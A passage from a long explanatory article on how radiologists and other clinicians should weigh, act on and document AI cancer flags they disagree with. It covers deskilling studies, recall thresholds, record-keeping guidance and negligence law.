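The fall also differed greatly between centres. The rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6% at the centre with the highest initial detection rate, but only from 21.7% to 20.9% at the centre with the lowest (the later rates are calculated from the paper's counts). Endoscopists at the better centre may have had more skill to lose, but its first three months may also have been unusually good, in which case a lower rate would tend to follow anyway. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call for randomised crossover trials.

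The Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Its 13 endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. Less experienced endoscopists found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% after, but this difference disappeared after adjustment for differences in patients and other factors.

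This doesn't directly contradict the Polish result. The Polish doctors were switching between AI and non-AI days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Their measure also ignored polyps under 5 mm, so it would have missed a fall in the detection of small adenomas. And their confidence interval for experienced endoscopists is compatible with anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies and has received consultancy fees from Olympus.)

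If the fall in Poland was real, some of AI's apparent advantage in the trials that favour it could come from doctors in the comparison group doing worse than usual because they had grown used to the software. Zhou considers this hard to support without checking, for each trial, whether those doctors had used AI before.

### When the flag arrives after the report

Some hospitals run software in the background after a radiologist has given an opinion. The software can then catch oversights without influencing the first reading. But the radiologist has moved on to other patients by the time the flag arrives, so the hospital has to decide in advance who will look at it.

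In *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on the CT scans of 10,333 patients at Shengjing Hospital in Shenyang, China. Radiologists read the scans without AI while software called LiON analysed them separately (ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Interventional AI-Human Collaboration for Liver Tumor Diagnosis*). According to Biotech Hunter's copy of the same registry entry, one radiologist wrote a report and a senior colleague reviewed it, as usual. The software's results were ready the following day.

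A dedicated senior radiologist then examined every disagreement between the software and the report. Difficult cases went to a panel of senior radiologists or to a multidisciplinary team, which could recommend more imaging, surgery or a change in drug treatment. So the radiologist who wrote the original report did not have to notice the flag or decide whether she had made a mistake.

This process found 51 lesions that the original reports had overlooked, 15 of them malignant, and led to 37 amended reports and 22 referrals to the multidisciplinary team. On average, it found one overlooked lesion per 200 patients and one overlooked cancer per 690, assuming that each was in a different patient. About 29% of the overlooked lesions were malignant, but this is not the PPV per flag, because the 51 don't include flags that the senior radiologist rejected. To estimate the workload, another hospital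 would need to know how many disagreements the senior radiologist had to review.

The 15 cancers were metastases, meaning they had spread to the liver from elsewhere, according to Xinhua's Turkish-language report *Çinli bilim insanlarının yapay zeka modeli* (August 2026). They averaged about 1 cm across and were faint or in unusual places. Doctors concentrating on the original tumour can overlook such spots. A late flag of this kind can be urgent even for a patient already receiving cancer care, because surgery planned for a cancer that seemed confined to one organ may no longer be the right treatment.

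When a late flag proves correct, the reviewing radiologist has to correct the report and tell the treating doctor directly, and that doctor has to contact the patient and change the plan if necessary. A doctor who has read the first report has little reason to open it again, and so may miss a correction that is only added to the patient's record.

The liver trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients lived longer or whether a third human reading would have found the same lesions. Alibaba's DAMO Academy developed the software with the hospital and other institutions. Zhang and colleagues call for comparative studies. Tundra Space's *Pragmatic RCT of AI-Assisted Reading for Malignant Hepatic Lesions on CE-CT* lists a planned randomised trial by the same hospital. That trial will test whether reading with AI is no worse than standard reporting, within a margin set in advance,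 in how many clinically significant liver cancers it misses.

A study of brain aneurysms (weak, bulging sections of artery) gives an idea of how many late flags may be false. According to Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans*, software ran unseen on 3,856 scans at the American hospital network Northwell Health. It produced 101 findings that were missing from the radiologists' reports, of which specialists confirmed 55 and rejected 46. If the alerts had been live, someone would have had to review one extra finding per 38 scans. Slightly more than half of the findings were real, compared with one in 18 of the marks on the emergency chest scans, but aneurysm software may not be a good guide to cancer software.

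### General practice and skin

A family doctor who receives a cancer risk score can ask about symptoms, examine the patient or order a blood test, but her main decision is whether to refer. A specialist can correct a false alarm after a referral, but without one, the patient may have to come back before anyone else considers cancer.

A score calculated from the patient's record also draws partly on what the doctor already knows. If she is worried about a patient's weight loss and the software gives a high score partly because of it, treating the score as independent confirmation would count the symptom twice. She should give the score more weight if it draws on something she had overlooked, such as a gradual change in blood results over several years. A low score is a poor reason to drop a concern about a lump that the record doesn't mention.

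Some health systems have a person review the software's flags before contacting the doctor. TechTarget's *Griffin Health combines AI & navigation in lung nodule follow-up program* describes a Connecticut health system where software searches radiology reports for lung nodules that doctors found by chance. The software produces a daily list for a navigator, a trained radiologic technologist, who checks each patient's record. Only if the recommended follow-up has not happened does she contact the family doctor's office, or the patient if there is no family doctor.

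Griffin's example shows how a prompt can reach a family doctor, but not whether doctors act on correct prompts more often as a result. The Mirai study at Chung's hospital doesn't show this either, because the hospital offered faster assessment directly to the women. A proper evaluation would record every prompt and referral, then check cancer registries for diagnoses among the patients doctors did not refer.

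With skin tools, wrongly accepting a reassuring result can be as dangerous as dismissing a flag. Suppose a program that scores photographs of moles has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. If 2% of the photographed moles are melanomas, about 8% of flagged moles and 0.25% of unflagged moles will be melanomas. But a doctor may photograph only the moles that already worry her. If 10% of those are melanomas, and the program performs equally well on them, about 1.4% of unflagged moles will be melanomas, more than five times as many. A doctor who would have referred the patient without the software should therefore be slow to change her mind when it doesn't flag the mole.

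## Deciding what to do about a disagreement and recording it

When software flags a possible cancer and the clinician sees nothing suspicious, she can override the flag, ask a colleague, order further imaging, arrange an early repeat scan, or recall or refer the patient. The best choice depends on the estimated chance of cancer and how much each option would burden the patient. A few quick checks can change that estimate considerably, so they come first.

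### Checking the flag

The clinician should first look again at the marked area, with the marks switched off so that the outline doesn't cover a faint edge. She should then search the rest of the image for cancer. On a chest X-ray, she should spend extra time on the areas beside the central structures of the chest and at the lung root, where airways and blood vessels enter the lung, because normal structures overlap there and can hide a tumour. In the chest X-rays that Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues reviewed, several of the cancers that radiologists had not reported were in these areas.

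The next step is to check earlier images, along with earlier AI results if the hospital has kept them. In the same collection, a 72-year-old smoker had two chest X-rays five months apart, both reported as normal. When the researchers ran the software on them afterwards, it marked possible nodules in both lungs on the first X-ray and one in the left upper lobe on the second. Nine months after the second X-ray, a CT scan showed a small stage 3a cancer at the top of the left lung. A repeated mark is weaker evidence than two independent opinions, since the same harmless shadow could trigger the software twice. But it makes it less likely that the mark came from a chance feature of one image, and a CT scan can usually settle the question.

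The patient's history and symptoms can matter more than the flag. One man in the collection, a 51-year-old with a history of smoking, had lost weight and coughed up blood. His X-ray was reported as normal, although the software marked a possible nodule near the centre of his chest. Ten months later he had stage IV lung cancer. His symptoms made cancer likely enough that a normal X-ray could not rule it out, even without the software's flag.

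Finally, the clinician should check that the maker intended the software for this kind of patient and scan. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a 2026 consultation draft, would make this a standard for every department. This standard can be hard to meet. The college's *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) cites a finding that for 41% of imaging AI products, it is unclear whether they are suitable for children.

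Even approved software can go wrong after a change elsewhere in the department. The same guidance describes a breast screening site where an upgrade to the mammography system tripled the AI's recall rate, so it flagged nearly half of all examinations. A radiologist who notices a sudden run of flags should give each one less weight and report the problem.

If the software is used outside its approved purpose, nobody knows how accurate its flag is. That is a reason for the clinician to ignore its score, but not to ignore a suspicious area that the mark has drawn to her attention.

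### When the chance of cancer is high enough to act

Suppose that a work-up, meaning recall and further tests, does an amount of harm H to a patient without cancer. For a patient with cancer, it does an amount of good B compared with overriding the flag. If her chance of cancer is p, the expected benefit is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. The work-up is worthwhile when the benefit is larger:

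p × B > (1 − p) × H

This rearranges to:

p > H ÷ (H + B)

If B is 50 times H, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%.

The ratio of 50 is a judgment rather than a measurement. H includes the anxious wait, the extra imaging and the occasional needless biopsy. B is the gain from finding the cancer now instead of later, which is less than the full value of treating it. B is large for an aggressive tumour, small for one that the next screen would catch in time, and negative for one that would never have caused symptoms. B is also smaller if the work-up might miss the cancer. At a ratio of 40 the threshold is 2.4%, and at 100 it is 1%.

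Anna, an invented patient, is 58 and has no symptoms. A radiologist working alone reads her screening mammogram as normal, and the software then marks an area in her left breast. Her earlier mammograms are at another hospital, and a second look at the area is inconclusive. Her estimated chance of cancer is 1.7%, the figure calculated earlier for a mammogram that the software flags after a single reader has judged it normal.

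With a threshold of 2%, the radiologist should not recall Anna, but the decision is close. Among 1,000 women like her, 17 have cancer. If a needless work-up counts as one unit of harm and recalling a woman with cancer brings 50 units of benefit, recalling all 1,000 would bring 850 units of benefit and 983 units of harm. Recall would become the better choice if the benefit for each woman with cancer were at least 58 units. Some women would value it that highly, and the 1.7% chance of cancer is only a rough estimate.

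### Why a second opinion can be right when recall is not

Asking a colleague for an opinion would burden Anna very little and could change the decision. Suppose that, among flagged women whom the first radiologist cleared, the colleague would recall 60% of those with cancer and 5% of those without it. The 60% is a guess. The 5% is a cautious estimate, since GEMINI's senior readers recalled about 3% of the flagged women in whom nobody found cancer.

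| Policy for 1,000 women like Anna | Women recalled | Cancers found now | Benefit minus harm, in units of H |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Override every flag | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall every woman | 1,000 | 17 | −133 |
| Recall only if the colleague is suspicious | 59 | 10 | +461, before the cost of the second looks |

If the colleague is suspicious, Anna's chance of cancer rises to about 17%, and the radiologist should recall her. If not, it falls to about 0.7%, and the radiologist can override the flag with more confidence. The second opinion is worthwhile as long as its burden is less than 0.46 times that of a needless work-up, and a few minutes of a colleague's time should be far less of a burden than that.

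If the time each second look takes is counted as a twentieth of H, asking a colleague first is the best of the three policies only when the chance of cancer is between about 0.3% and 4.3%. Below that range, second looks find too few cancers to justify the time. Above it, the radiologist should recall the woman straight away, because the colleague would wrongly reassure too many women with cancer.

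A colleague's second opinion is less useful if she already knows that the radiologist thinks the flagged area is harmless, so it is better to show her the images and ask what she sees before explaining the disagreement. In double-reading programmes, arbitration or a consensus discussion can provide this second opinion.

The same reasoning applies to further imaging, but H differs for each test. A repeat chest X-ray with nipple markers does very little harm. If its benefit to a patient with cancer were 500 times its harm to a patient without it, the X-ray would be worth doing even when the chance of cancer was only 0.2%. A biopsy does more harm and requires a higher chance of cancer, so it usually comes after imaging has confirmed that there is something to sample.

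Short-interval follow-up means repeating the scan sooner than usual, often after six months, to see whether anything has changed. It suits a visible spot that a later scan can measure, such as a small lung nodule. American breast radiologists commonly use it for findings with no more than a 2% chance of cancer, once further imaging has shown that they are probably benign. It isn't a good fit for Anna, because her radiologist can't see anything definite to measure. If she does have cancer, it could also grow during the six-month wait.

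### What to write down

A useful record lets another clinician see what the software flagged and why the reader disagreed. It should cover four things:

- that the reader saw the flag, including where the mark was and any score
- what she looked at again, including the dates of any earlier images
- why she overrode the flag, in terms of this patient's images and history
- what happens next, who will do it and by when

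Suppose that Anna's radiologist asks a colleague, who finds nothing suspicious. A good entry might read:

> Screening mammogram, 5 October 2026. I read both breasts as normal before opening the AI result. The AI marked a 9 mm area in the upper outer left breast, with a score of 62 (product and version saved with the images). I re-examined this area and the rest of both breasts with the marks off. The area looks like overlapping normal tissue, with no mass, distortion or calcifications. No symptoms are recorded. Dr Shah read the images before hearing my opinion and found nothing suspicious. I am not recalling her today. I have requested the 2024 mammograms and will compare them by 19 October. If the area is new, I will recall her. If not, her next routine screen is in October 2027.

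A poor entry might read:

> AI flag noted, false positive. Correlate clinically.

The poor entry gives no location, so nobody could later tell whether a cancer appeared at the marked spot. The radiologist calls the flag a false positive, which she can't yet know; she knows only that she saw nothing suspicious. She could have written the entry without reopening the images, and it includes no reason that applies to this patient. "The AI marks too many calcifications" would be little better, since it describes the software and not the breast. "Correlate clinically" appears to be a request to another doctor, but it doesn't specify which doctor or what to do.

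The reader should write the entry when she makes the decision. The General Medical Council's *Annex* of extracts from *Good medical practice*, the core standards for UK doctors, defines contemporaneous records as those made at the time of the events or as soon as possible afterwards. She should date any later addition and leave the original entry unchanged. An explanation first written after a cancer diagnosis is much less convincing, including to a court.

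Someone also needs to notice if a follow-up plan fails. If Anna's old mammograms never arrive, the note alone will not alert anyone. When the radiologist signs the report, she can create a task with a due date, assign it to a named person, and have it appear on a list if it becomes overdue. That person should close the task only after someone has read the new result and acted on it. Booking a scan is not enough, because patients miss appointments and results can go to a doctor who has left. The navigator at Griffin Health does a similar job for lung nodules.

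### What professional bodies ask for

Professional bodies agree that the clinician remains responsible for the decision, but they differ on how much of it she must record.

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) has the strictest policy. Under its 2024 policy, a physician who departs from an AI recommendation should document the reason and be ready to defend it if the patient is harmed. She should also be ready to explain why she followed a recommendation, even if the outcome was good. FSMB also says that she can't ignore a result once the tool has produced it, and that the record must show how she used it. The policy is not binding, but FSMB's member boards have the authority to regulate physicians, as the legal news site JD Supra points out. From 2015 to 2019, 6% of the boards' disciplinary actions were for inadequate records.

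Under FSMB's policy, the reason for disagreeing with the AI should generally be that following it would not uphold the standard of care. This makes sense for a dangerous treatment recommendation but fits cancer flags badly. Recalling Anna would probably also be acceptable care, and her radiologist decides against it because the likely harm slightly outweighs the likely benefit.

The American College of Radiology leaves more to each practice. The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the college's council approved in 2026, advises practices to consider whether radiologists report the AI's output and whether it agrees with their own reading. The college notes that some states may legally require radiologists to report the output, and that the document does not set a legal standard of care. The European Society of Breast Imaging is more permissive still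 and does not expect an explanation in the report.

In the UK, the General Medical Council's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI, but has no separate rule for recording when they override it. Doctors still have a general duty to keep clear and accurate records. They must also report incidents in which software puts, or could put, a patient at risk. A single false alarm that a radiologist easily rejects would not normally seem to qualify, but the upgrade that tripled the AI's recall rate probably would.

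In its 2026 monitoring guidance, the Royal College of Radiologists asks departments to track how often readers and AI disagree, and to train staff to recognise when to question or override the software. Its *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) tells departments to train readers to interpret the images before opening the AI's findings. It also says that anyone who can see those findings must be able to tell that they are provisional until a trained reporter has validated them.

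The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) says doctors should note the use of AI whenever it influences a clinical decision. They should also record their reasons for not following the AI if that decision has significant implications for the patient's care.

| | Recording an override | Storing the AI's output | Telling patients |
|---|---|---|---|
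| FSMB | Document the reason | Record how the physician used the result | Disclose when and how AI is used, and obtain consent first |
| American College of Radiology | Each practice considers whether to report disagreements | Each practice applies its own retention policy | Each practice applies its own transparency policy |
| General Medical Council | General duty to keep good records | No separate rule in its AI guidance | Discuss the technology, its uncertainties and the alternatives |
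| Royal College of Radiologists | Departments track disagreement rates | Draft standard: send results to the image archive and the reporting system | Train staff to answer patients' questions |
| Medical Council of New Zealand | Give reasons if the implications are significant | Note AI use that influences a decision | Tell patients explicitly about high-risk AI, and obtain consent if its role is significant |

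**Storing the AI output.** A hospital that keeps only the radiologist's report may be unable to show which AI output she saw, because rerunning the software after an update could give a different result. Since October 2024, UK regulations have required providers to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-ray and other ionising-radiation images, but the inventory need only list the current version and the year it was installed. If the hospital updated the software during that year, the inventory would not show which version flagged a patient in March. It is safer to save the version, score and marks with the examination.

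AI marks permanently drawn on a scan can influence the next person who reads it. In its consultation draft, the Royal College of Radiologists prefers marks that a reader can switch on and off, though it still accepts copies of the image with permanent marks. Stored output can also mislead a family doctor who sees a high score without the radiologist's reasons for rejecting it. The American College of Radiology asks practices to decide whether output enters the record directly or only after a qualified reader has reviewed it.

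**Telling patients.** Most of this guidance is about telling patients that a service uses AI. A screening programme could do this partly in its invitation letter. The New Zealand guidance adds that when doctors need consent, they should explain how declining AI would affect the patient's care.

It is harder to decide whether to tell a woman that software flagged her mammogram and a radiologist disagreed. Telling every woman with a dismissed flag would worry many who don't have cancer. But a radiologist should tell a woman about the flag if the plan depends on her, for example if she needs to return in six months. There is also a good case for telling her when the decision is as close as Anna's, because the harms (H) and benefits (B) are hers. Anna's doctor could say that the software marked an area, that two radiologists found nothing suspicious there, and that cancer is unlikely but possible.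 The doctor should also ask Anna to report any new lump or other change without waiting for the next screen.

### Is it practical to record every override?

The work of explaining disagreements depends on how often the software and readers disagree. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts in a group of 260,739 women, or about one per 226 women. If each explanation took a minute, explaining them all would have taken about 19 hours across the whole study. GEMINI's senior readers dismissed flags on 1,290 of 10,889 women, or about one in eight. Explaining every disagreement could become impractical on chest CT. The AI's output and the radiologist's report differed in some way on 546 of the 650 scans at Massachusetts General Hospital, and writing a paragraph about each difference would take time away from reading the scans.

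Many departments have little time to spare. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, 37% of radiology departments say AI has increased their workload, while 56% report no effect. Under the college's draft standards, AI should not add to the burden on radiologists.

The software can do some of the recording automatically by logging each flag, its score, the software version and whether the reader opened the flag. The American College of Radiology (2026) runs a registry called Assess-AI that compares AI output with findings extracted from radiologists' reports, so nobody has to record each disagreement by hand. However, the college's list of supported uses includes brain haemorrhage and bone age but not cancer detection. The comparison also may not show why the reader disagreed.

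The other objection is that written explanations encourage defensive testing, in which a doctor orders tests mainly to protect herself. If only an override needs a reason, accepting the flag becomes the easier choice. Fear of liability adds to the pressure to accept it. The American Medical Association's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (November 2024) calls liability for poorly performing AI one of physicians' most significant concerns. *Why ChatGPT can't get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, an opinion article on the South African trade site Bizcommunity, claims that insurers require doctors to record why they agreed or disagreed with AI, but it cites no insurer's rules.

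There seems to be little direct evidence on whether recording overrides leads to more recalls, but the harm could be large. If having to justify an override led radiologists to recall every woman like Anna, they would recall 983 healthy women per 1,000 flags, compared with 49 if they asked a colleague first. FSMB also expects a rationale for following the AI, which partly removes the incentive to recall. A service can go further by making the two entries equally short and by telling radiologists that a reasoned override is acceptable even if it later proves wrong.

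The New Zealand rule is the most workable of these approaches, but "significant implications" needs a local definition, because almost any dismissed cancer flag could have serious consequences if the flag was right. A practical test is whether accepting the flag would have changed the patient's care. If the software marks an obvious nipple shadow, the automatic log is enough. If accepting the mark would have meant a recall, a scan or a referral, the reader should add a brief reason, such as "surgical scar, unchanged since 2021". The reader needs to write an entry as long as Anna's only after hesitating, asking for a second opinion or leaving something to follow up. A drop-down list of reasons would be faster, but readers may soon pick the same one every time, so it should include space for a few words about the image.

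## How negligence law and mock jurors judge a dismissed flag

A patient whose radiologist dismissed a correct flag must still show that the radiologist owed her a duty of care, breached it by falling below the standard of care, and by that breach caused her damage, meaning harm for which a court can award compensation. The flag may help her prove breach, but it helps much less with causation, because she has to show that acting on it would have changed what happened to her.

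Courts in different countries ask similar questions but differ in who answers them. American jurors usually choose between experts hired by the two sides, while German courts appoint independent experts whose opinions often settle the matter (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). In England, a judge without a jury decides nearly all clinical negligence claims.

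### Duty of care

Radiologists owe patients reasonable care in reading their scans, and the parties to a lawsuit rarely dispute this. But the duty can be narrow. Relias Media's *Defense Ruling on Appeal for Radiologist Who Reviewed and Reported Imaging Results* describes an American woman who told a member of the imaging staff that she had felt a lump. The referral did not mention it, and the radiologist, who never spoke to her, reported nothing suspicious on the mammogram. A year later she had breast cancer. An appeals court ruled that the claim against the radiologist should have been dismissed because the duty was limited to reading the images and reporting on them.

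Even a narrow duty like this would probably include considering a flag, since the flag concerns the images themselves. The duty would not cover an alert the radiologist never received. In PRAIM, radiologists using an ordinary viewer could not see the software's alerts, so they could hardly be at fault for rejecting one.

### Breach in English law

The basic English test for medical negligence comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors in her field accepts as proper, even if most would have acted differently. A radiologist can therefore defend dismissing an AI flag by showing that a responsible body of radiologists, seeing the same images and the same flag, would also have called the images normal.

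In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added a limit by holding that the experts' opinion must have a logical basis and that they must have weighed the risks against the benefits. Judges can reject a respected body of opinion on this ground, but rarely do. Closing alerts unread to save time would be hard to defend even if many radiologists did it, because a second look takes only seconds when a missed cancer can kill.

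The most relevant precedent may be *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (2000), which was won by women who developed cervical cancer after screeners had reported their smears as negative. The court asked what the slides showed, whether a reasonably careful screener could have failed to see it, and whether a competent screener who did see it could have treated the slide as negative. The judge had to decide what a slide showed as a question of fact, even where the experts disagreed.

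If the software correctly outlined a cancer, the radiologist would struggle to argue that a careful reader could have overlooked that area. The dispute would instead be about whether a competent reader looking straight at it could have judged it harmless. She would have a reasonable defence if the cancer appeared as a subtle distortion that looked like overlapping tissue, but not if it was an obvious mass.

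No English court appears to have applied these tests to a dismissed AI flag. Arab48's *بريطانيا* (2026) reports a warning from a British doctors' defence organisation that doctors could be held fully responsible for AI errors under current law. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against hospitals in England, was preparing guidance on AI liability in June 2026.

### Breach in American law

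American courts traditionally judged doctors by professional custom, meaning the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) notes that some jurisdictions now ask instead what a reasonable physician would have done. Under either standard, jurors usually hear an expert from each side.

In a case like Anna's, the patient's expert might say that a careful radiologist would have seen the abnormality, at the latest when the software outlined it. The defence expert might say that the area looked like normal tissue and that radiologists properly dismiss most such marks. The jury would probably also want to know what the radiologist did after the flag appeared. It would help the radiologist's defence if she had looked again, checked an old mammogram or asked a colleague. The patient's lawyer would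 have an easier case if she had overridden the flag only because she generally disliked the software.

Either side can cite professional guidance, but it doesn't decide the case. The Federation of State Medical Boards expects clinicians to document their reason for departing from an AI recommendation, and a lawyer could point out that a clinician didn't. Poor documentation makes an override harder to defend, but the clinician's reading of the images can still have been reasonable.

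### Hindsight

By the time of a trial, everyone knows the patient had cancer and where it was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who says that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and even lay jurors can see it, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it.

A correct AI mark makes this problem worse, because it appears to prove that the cancer was detectable on the day. The mark is some evidence of that, since the software made it without information about the patient's outcome. But the jury sees one mark, chosen because it was right, whereas the radiologist saw it among many that were wrong. In GEMINI, only 11 of the 1,345 flags that senior readers reviewed led to a cancer diagnosis. A juror who heard that the other 1,334 did not would see such a flag very differently.

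To reduce hindsight bias, expert witnesses can review the patient's mammogram in a batch with others, all showing the software's marks, and say which women they would recall. If most of the experts would not recall the patient, the radiologist's decision to override the software looks reasonable. Radiologists in the Swiss study of interval cancers found nothing abnormal on most of the earlier screening mammograms, even when looking back. A patient with one of those mammograms would find it hard to prove that her radiologist should have seen the cancer, whatever the software had marked.

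### Would acting on the flag have changed the outcome?

Even if the override was careless, the patient has to show that a proper response would have led to an earlier diagnosis, and that this would have improved her outcome. Courts usually ask whether each is more likely than not.

A radiologist who never opened an alert might argue that she would have dismissed it anyway. In *Bolitho*, a doctor who had failed to attend a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties made a similar argument, saying that even if she had come, she would not have put a tube into his airway. The House of Lords rejected the claim against her because a responsible body of opinion supported that decision, so it would not have been negligent. By the same reasoning, a patient whose radiologist ignored an alert would have to show that the radiologist would have acted on it if she had opened it, or that any competent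 reader would have.

Causation is particularly hard to prove if the software marked the wrong place, as it often did in the NHS arbitration study. The radiologist may have been right about the marked area, and further tests there might have found nothing. The patient would have a better argument, which doesn't rely on the flag, that the radiologist should have seen the cancer elsewhere in the image.

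Sometimes an earlier diagnosis would have made little difference, because the cancer may already have spread when the flag appeared, or may have grown so slowly that the patient needed the same treatment a year later. If it grew slowly, she might recover damages for extra anxiety or a more extensive operation, but not for a death or a shortened life.

Courts disagree about whether to compensate patients who lost only a chance of survival. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), an English doctor told a man that a cancerous lump under his arm was harmless. The delay cut his chance of surviving disease-free for ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three to two, because even with prompt treatment he would probably not have survived that long. Some American states do compensate patients for the lost chance. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts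 allowed proportionally reduced damages for a man who had died of stomach cancer, although the jury had put his original chance of survival at 37.5%.

Causation is easier to prove if the patient's original outlook was good. In Portland, Oregon, a jury awarded $7.8 million to the family of Wendi Lui, who died of lung cancer after a radiologist missed a mass two years in a row, according to Hindustan Times' *Grieving Portland family awarded $7.8 million after doctor missed a cancerous mass*. Head Topics' *Jury Awards $7.8 Million to Family of Oregon Woman* says that the mass was visible on a breast MRI in 2018, doubled within a year and had reached four lymph nodes by the time surgeons removed it. Her original chance of survival was 85–90%, so the jury could find that earlier treatment would probably have saved her. Neither press report mentions AI.

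### No reported case on an ignored cancer flag

As of late November 2026, there appeared to be no reported case, decided or filed, about a clinician ignoring a correct AI cancer flag. Tacconelli and colleagues also say there are too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study how courts judge them.

Patients may still have complained. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that most malpractice cases settle out of court and off the public record, and that those reaching trial take years. Lui's husband turned down settlements that would have required him to stay silent. He sued in 2024 over scans from 2018 and 2019, so a patient whose doctor dismissed a flag in 2023 could still be years from a verdict. Earlier imaging technologies also took years to reach the courts. Berlin's figures for Cook County, Illinois, show that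 the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction. The gap was eight years for CT and four for MRI.

The known lawsuits over medical AI concern other problems, so they would not help a court judge a radiologist who looked at an area marked by AI and disagreed. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟* describes claims by two patients who had strokes after sinus surgery with a navigation system, and a dispute over an insurer's algorithm for deciding when to stop paying for care. Reuters' *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition* (2026) describes a man's claim that a chatbot's advice delayed treatment for blood clots in his lungs.

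### Does the law favour usual care?

Legal scholars have had almost no cases to go on, so they have reasoned from general principles. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) argued that existing American law protects doctors who keep to usual care. They considered eight scenarios, which varied whether the AI recommended standard care, whether it was right, and whether the doctor followed it. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they concluded that a doctor would be liable only if she departed from the standard of care and the patient was injured as a result. Doctors were therefore legally safest using AI to confirm decisions they would have made anyway. Price and colleagues saw this as a problem, because doctors might then reject AI advice that was better than usual care.

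Their argument is about recommendations in general, but it can apply to a cancer flag. If competent radiologists would have recalled the woman on the images alone, recall was the usual care, and failing to recall her was a breach with or without the software. If they would have called the images normal, not recalling her was the usual care, even though the software proved right. On this reasoning, a correct flag doesn't create liability by itself, but it matters as a prompt that a careful radiologist should have considered and as evidence of what the radiologist could have seen.

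Price and colleagues thought AI might eventually become part of the standard of care, according to MedTech Dive. But they predicted, in a passage quoted by HealthExec, that courts would accept reliance on AI as a defence for unusual care well before they held doctors liable for rejecting AI recommendations.

Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told MDedge that doctors might one day face legal risk for not using AI to look for blood clots in the lungs, but that "we're not at that stage yet". Medical Economics (2025) described focus groups of 18 American and European surgeons, who did not see AI as part of the current standard of care, though many expected it to become so. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for failing to use highly accurate tools, and warns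 that this could pressure them to defer to AI against their own judgment.

Even if using AI becomes usual care, radiologists may not be expected to accept all its flags. Radiologists in PRAIM rejected about half of the alerts they saw, and GEMINI's senior readers dismissed 96% of the flags they reviewed. A court asking how careful users treat this software would find that they look again and often disagree with it. A radiologist would be more exposed to liability if she worked without software that nearly all her peers used, or never looked at its output. She would also be more exposed if she overrode a flag against local protocol. MASAI, for example, recalled women with the very highest scores unless the radiologist identified an obvious false positive.

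### Do lay people judge doctors by usual care?

Tobia and colleagues tested these ideas on American adults in March 2020. Participants read about a doctor treating a patient for ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

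Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment with new American participants in 2023 and with German physicians, who stood in for court-appointed experts. Higher ratings mean that the doctor looked more reasonable:

| The doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
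| Accepted nonstandard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the German figure for accepting nonstandard advice as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

In both surveys, Americans rated a doctor who rejected nonstandard AI advice and gave the standard dose lower than one who accepted standard advice. The ratings should have been equal if usual care were all that mattered. Keeping to usual care seems to protect a doctor less in the eyes of lay people than Price and colleagues' reading of the law suggests, at least when an AI has recommended something else.

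Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. Two American surveys have not shown this so far. The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023, but the surveys recruited people differently and excluded different shares of them, so the fall may not reflect a real change in attitudes.

These experiments concern drug doses, where the standard is a known number. A radiologist deciding whether a faint shadow is suspicious has no such number, so the results are only indirect evidence about dismissed flags.

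### The experiment on missed brain bleeds and cancers

A more relevant experiment appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird of Brown University and their colleagues asked lay people to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed (652 participants) or cancer in a patient's chest (682 participants). The patient with cancer was treated late and died, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

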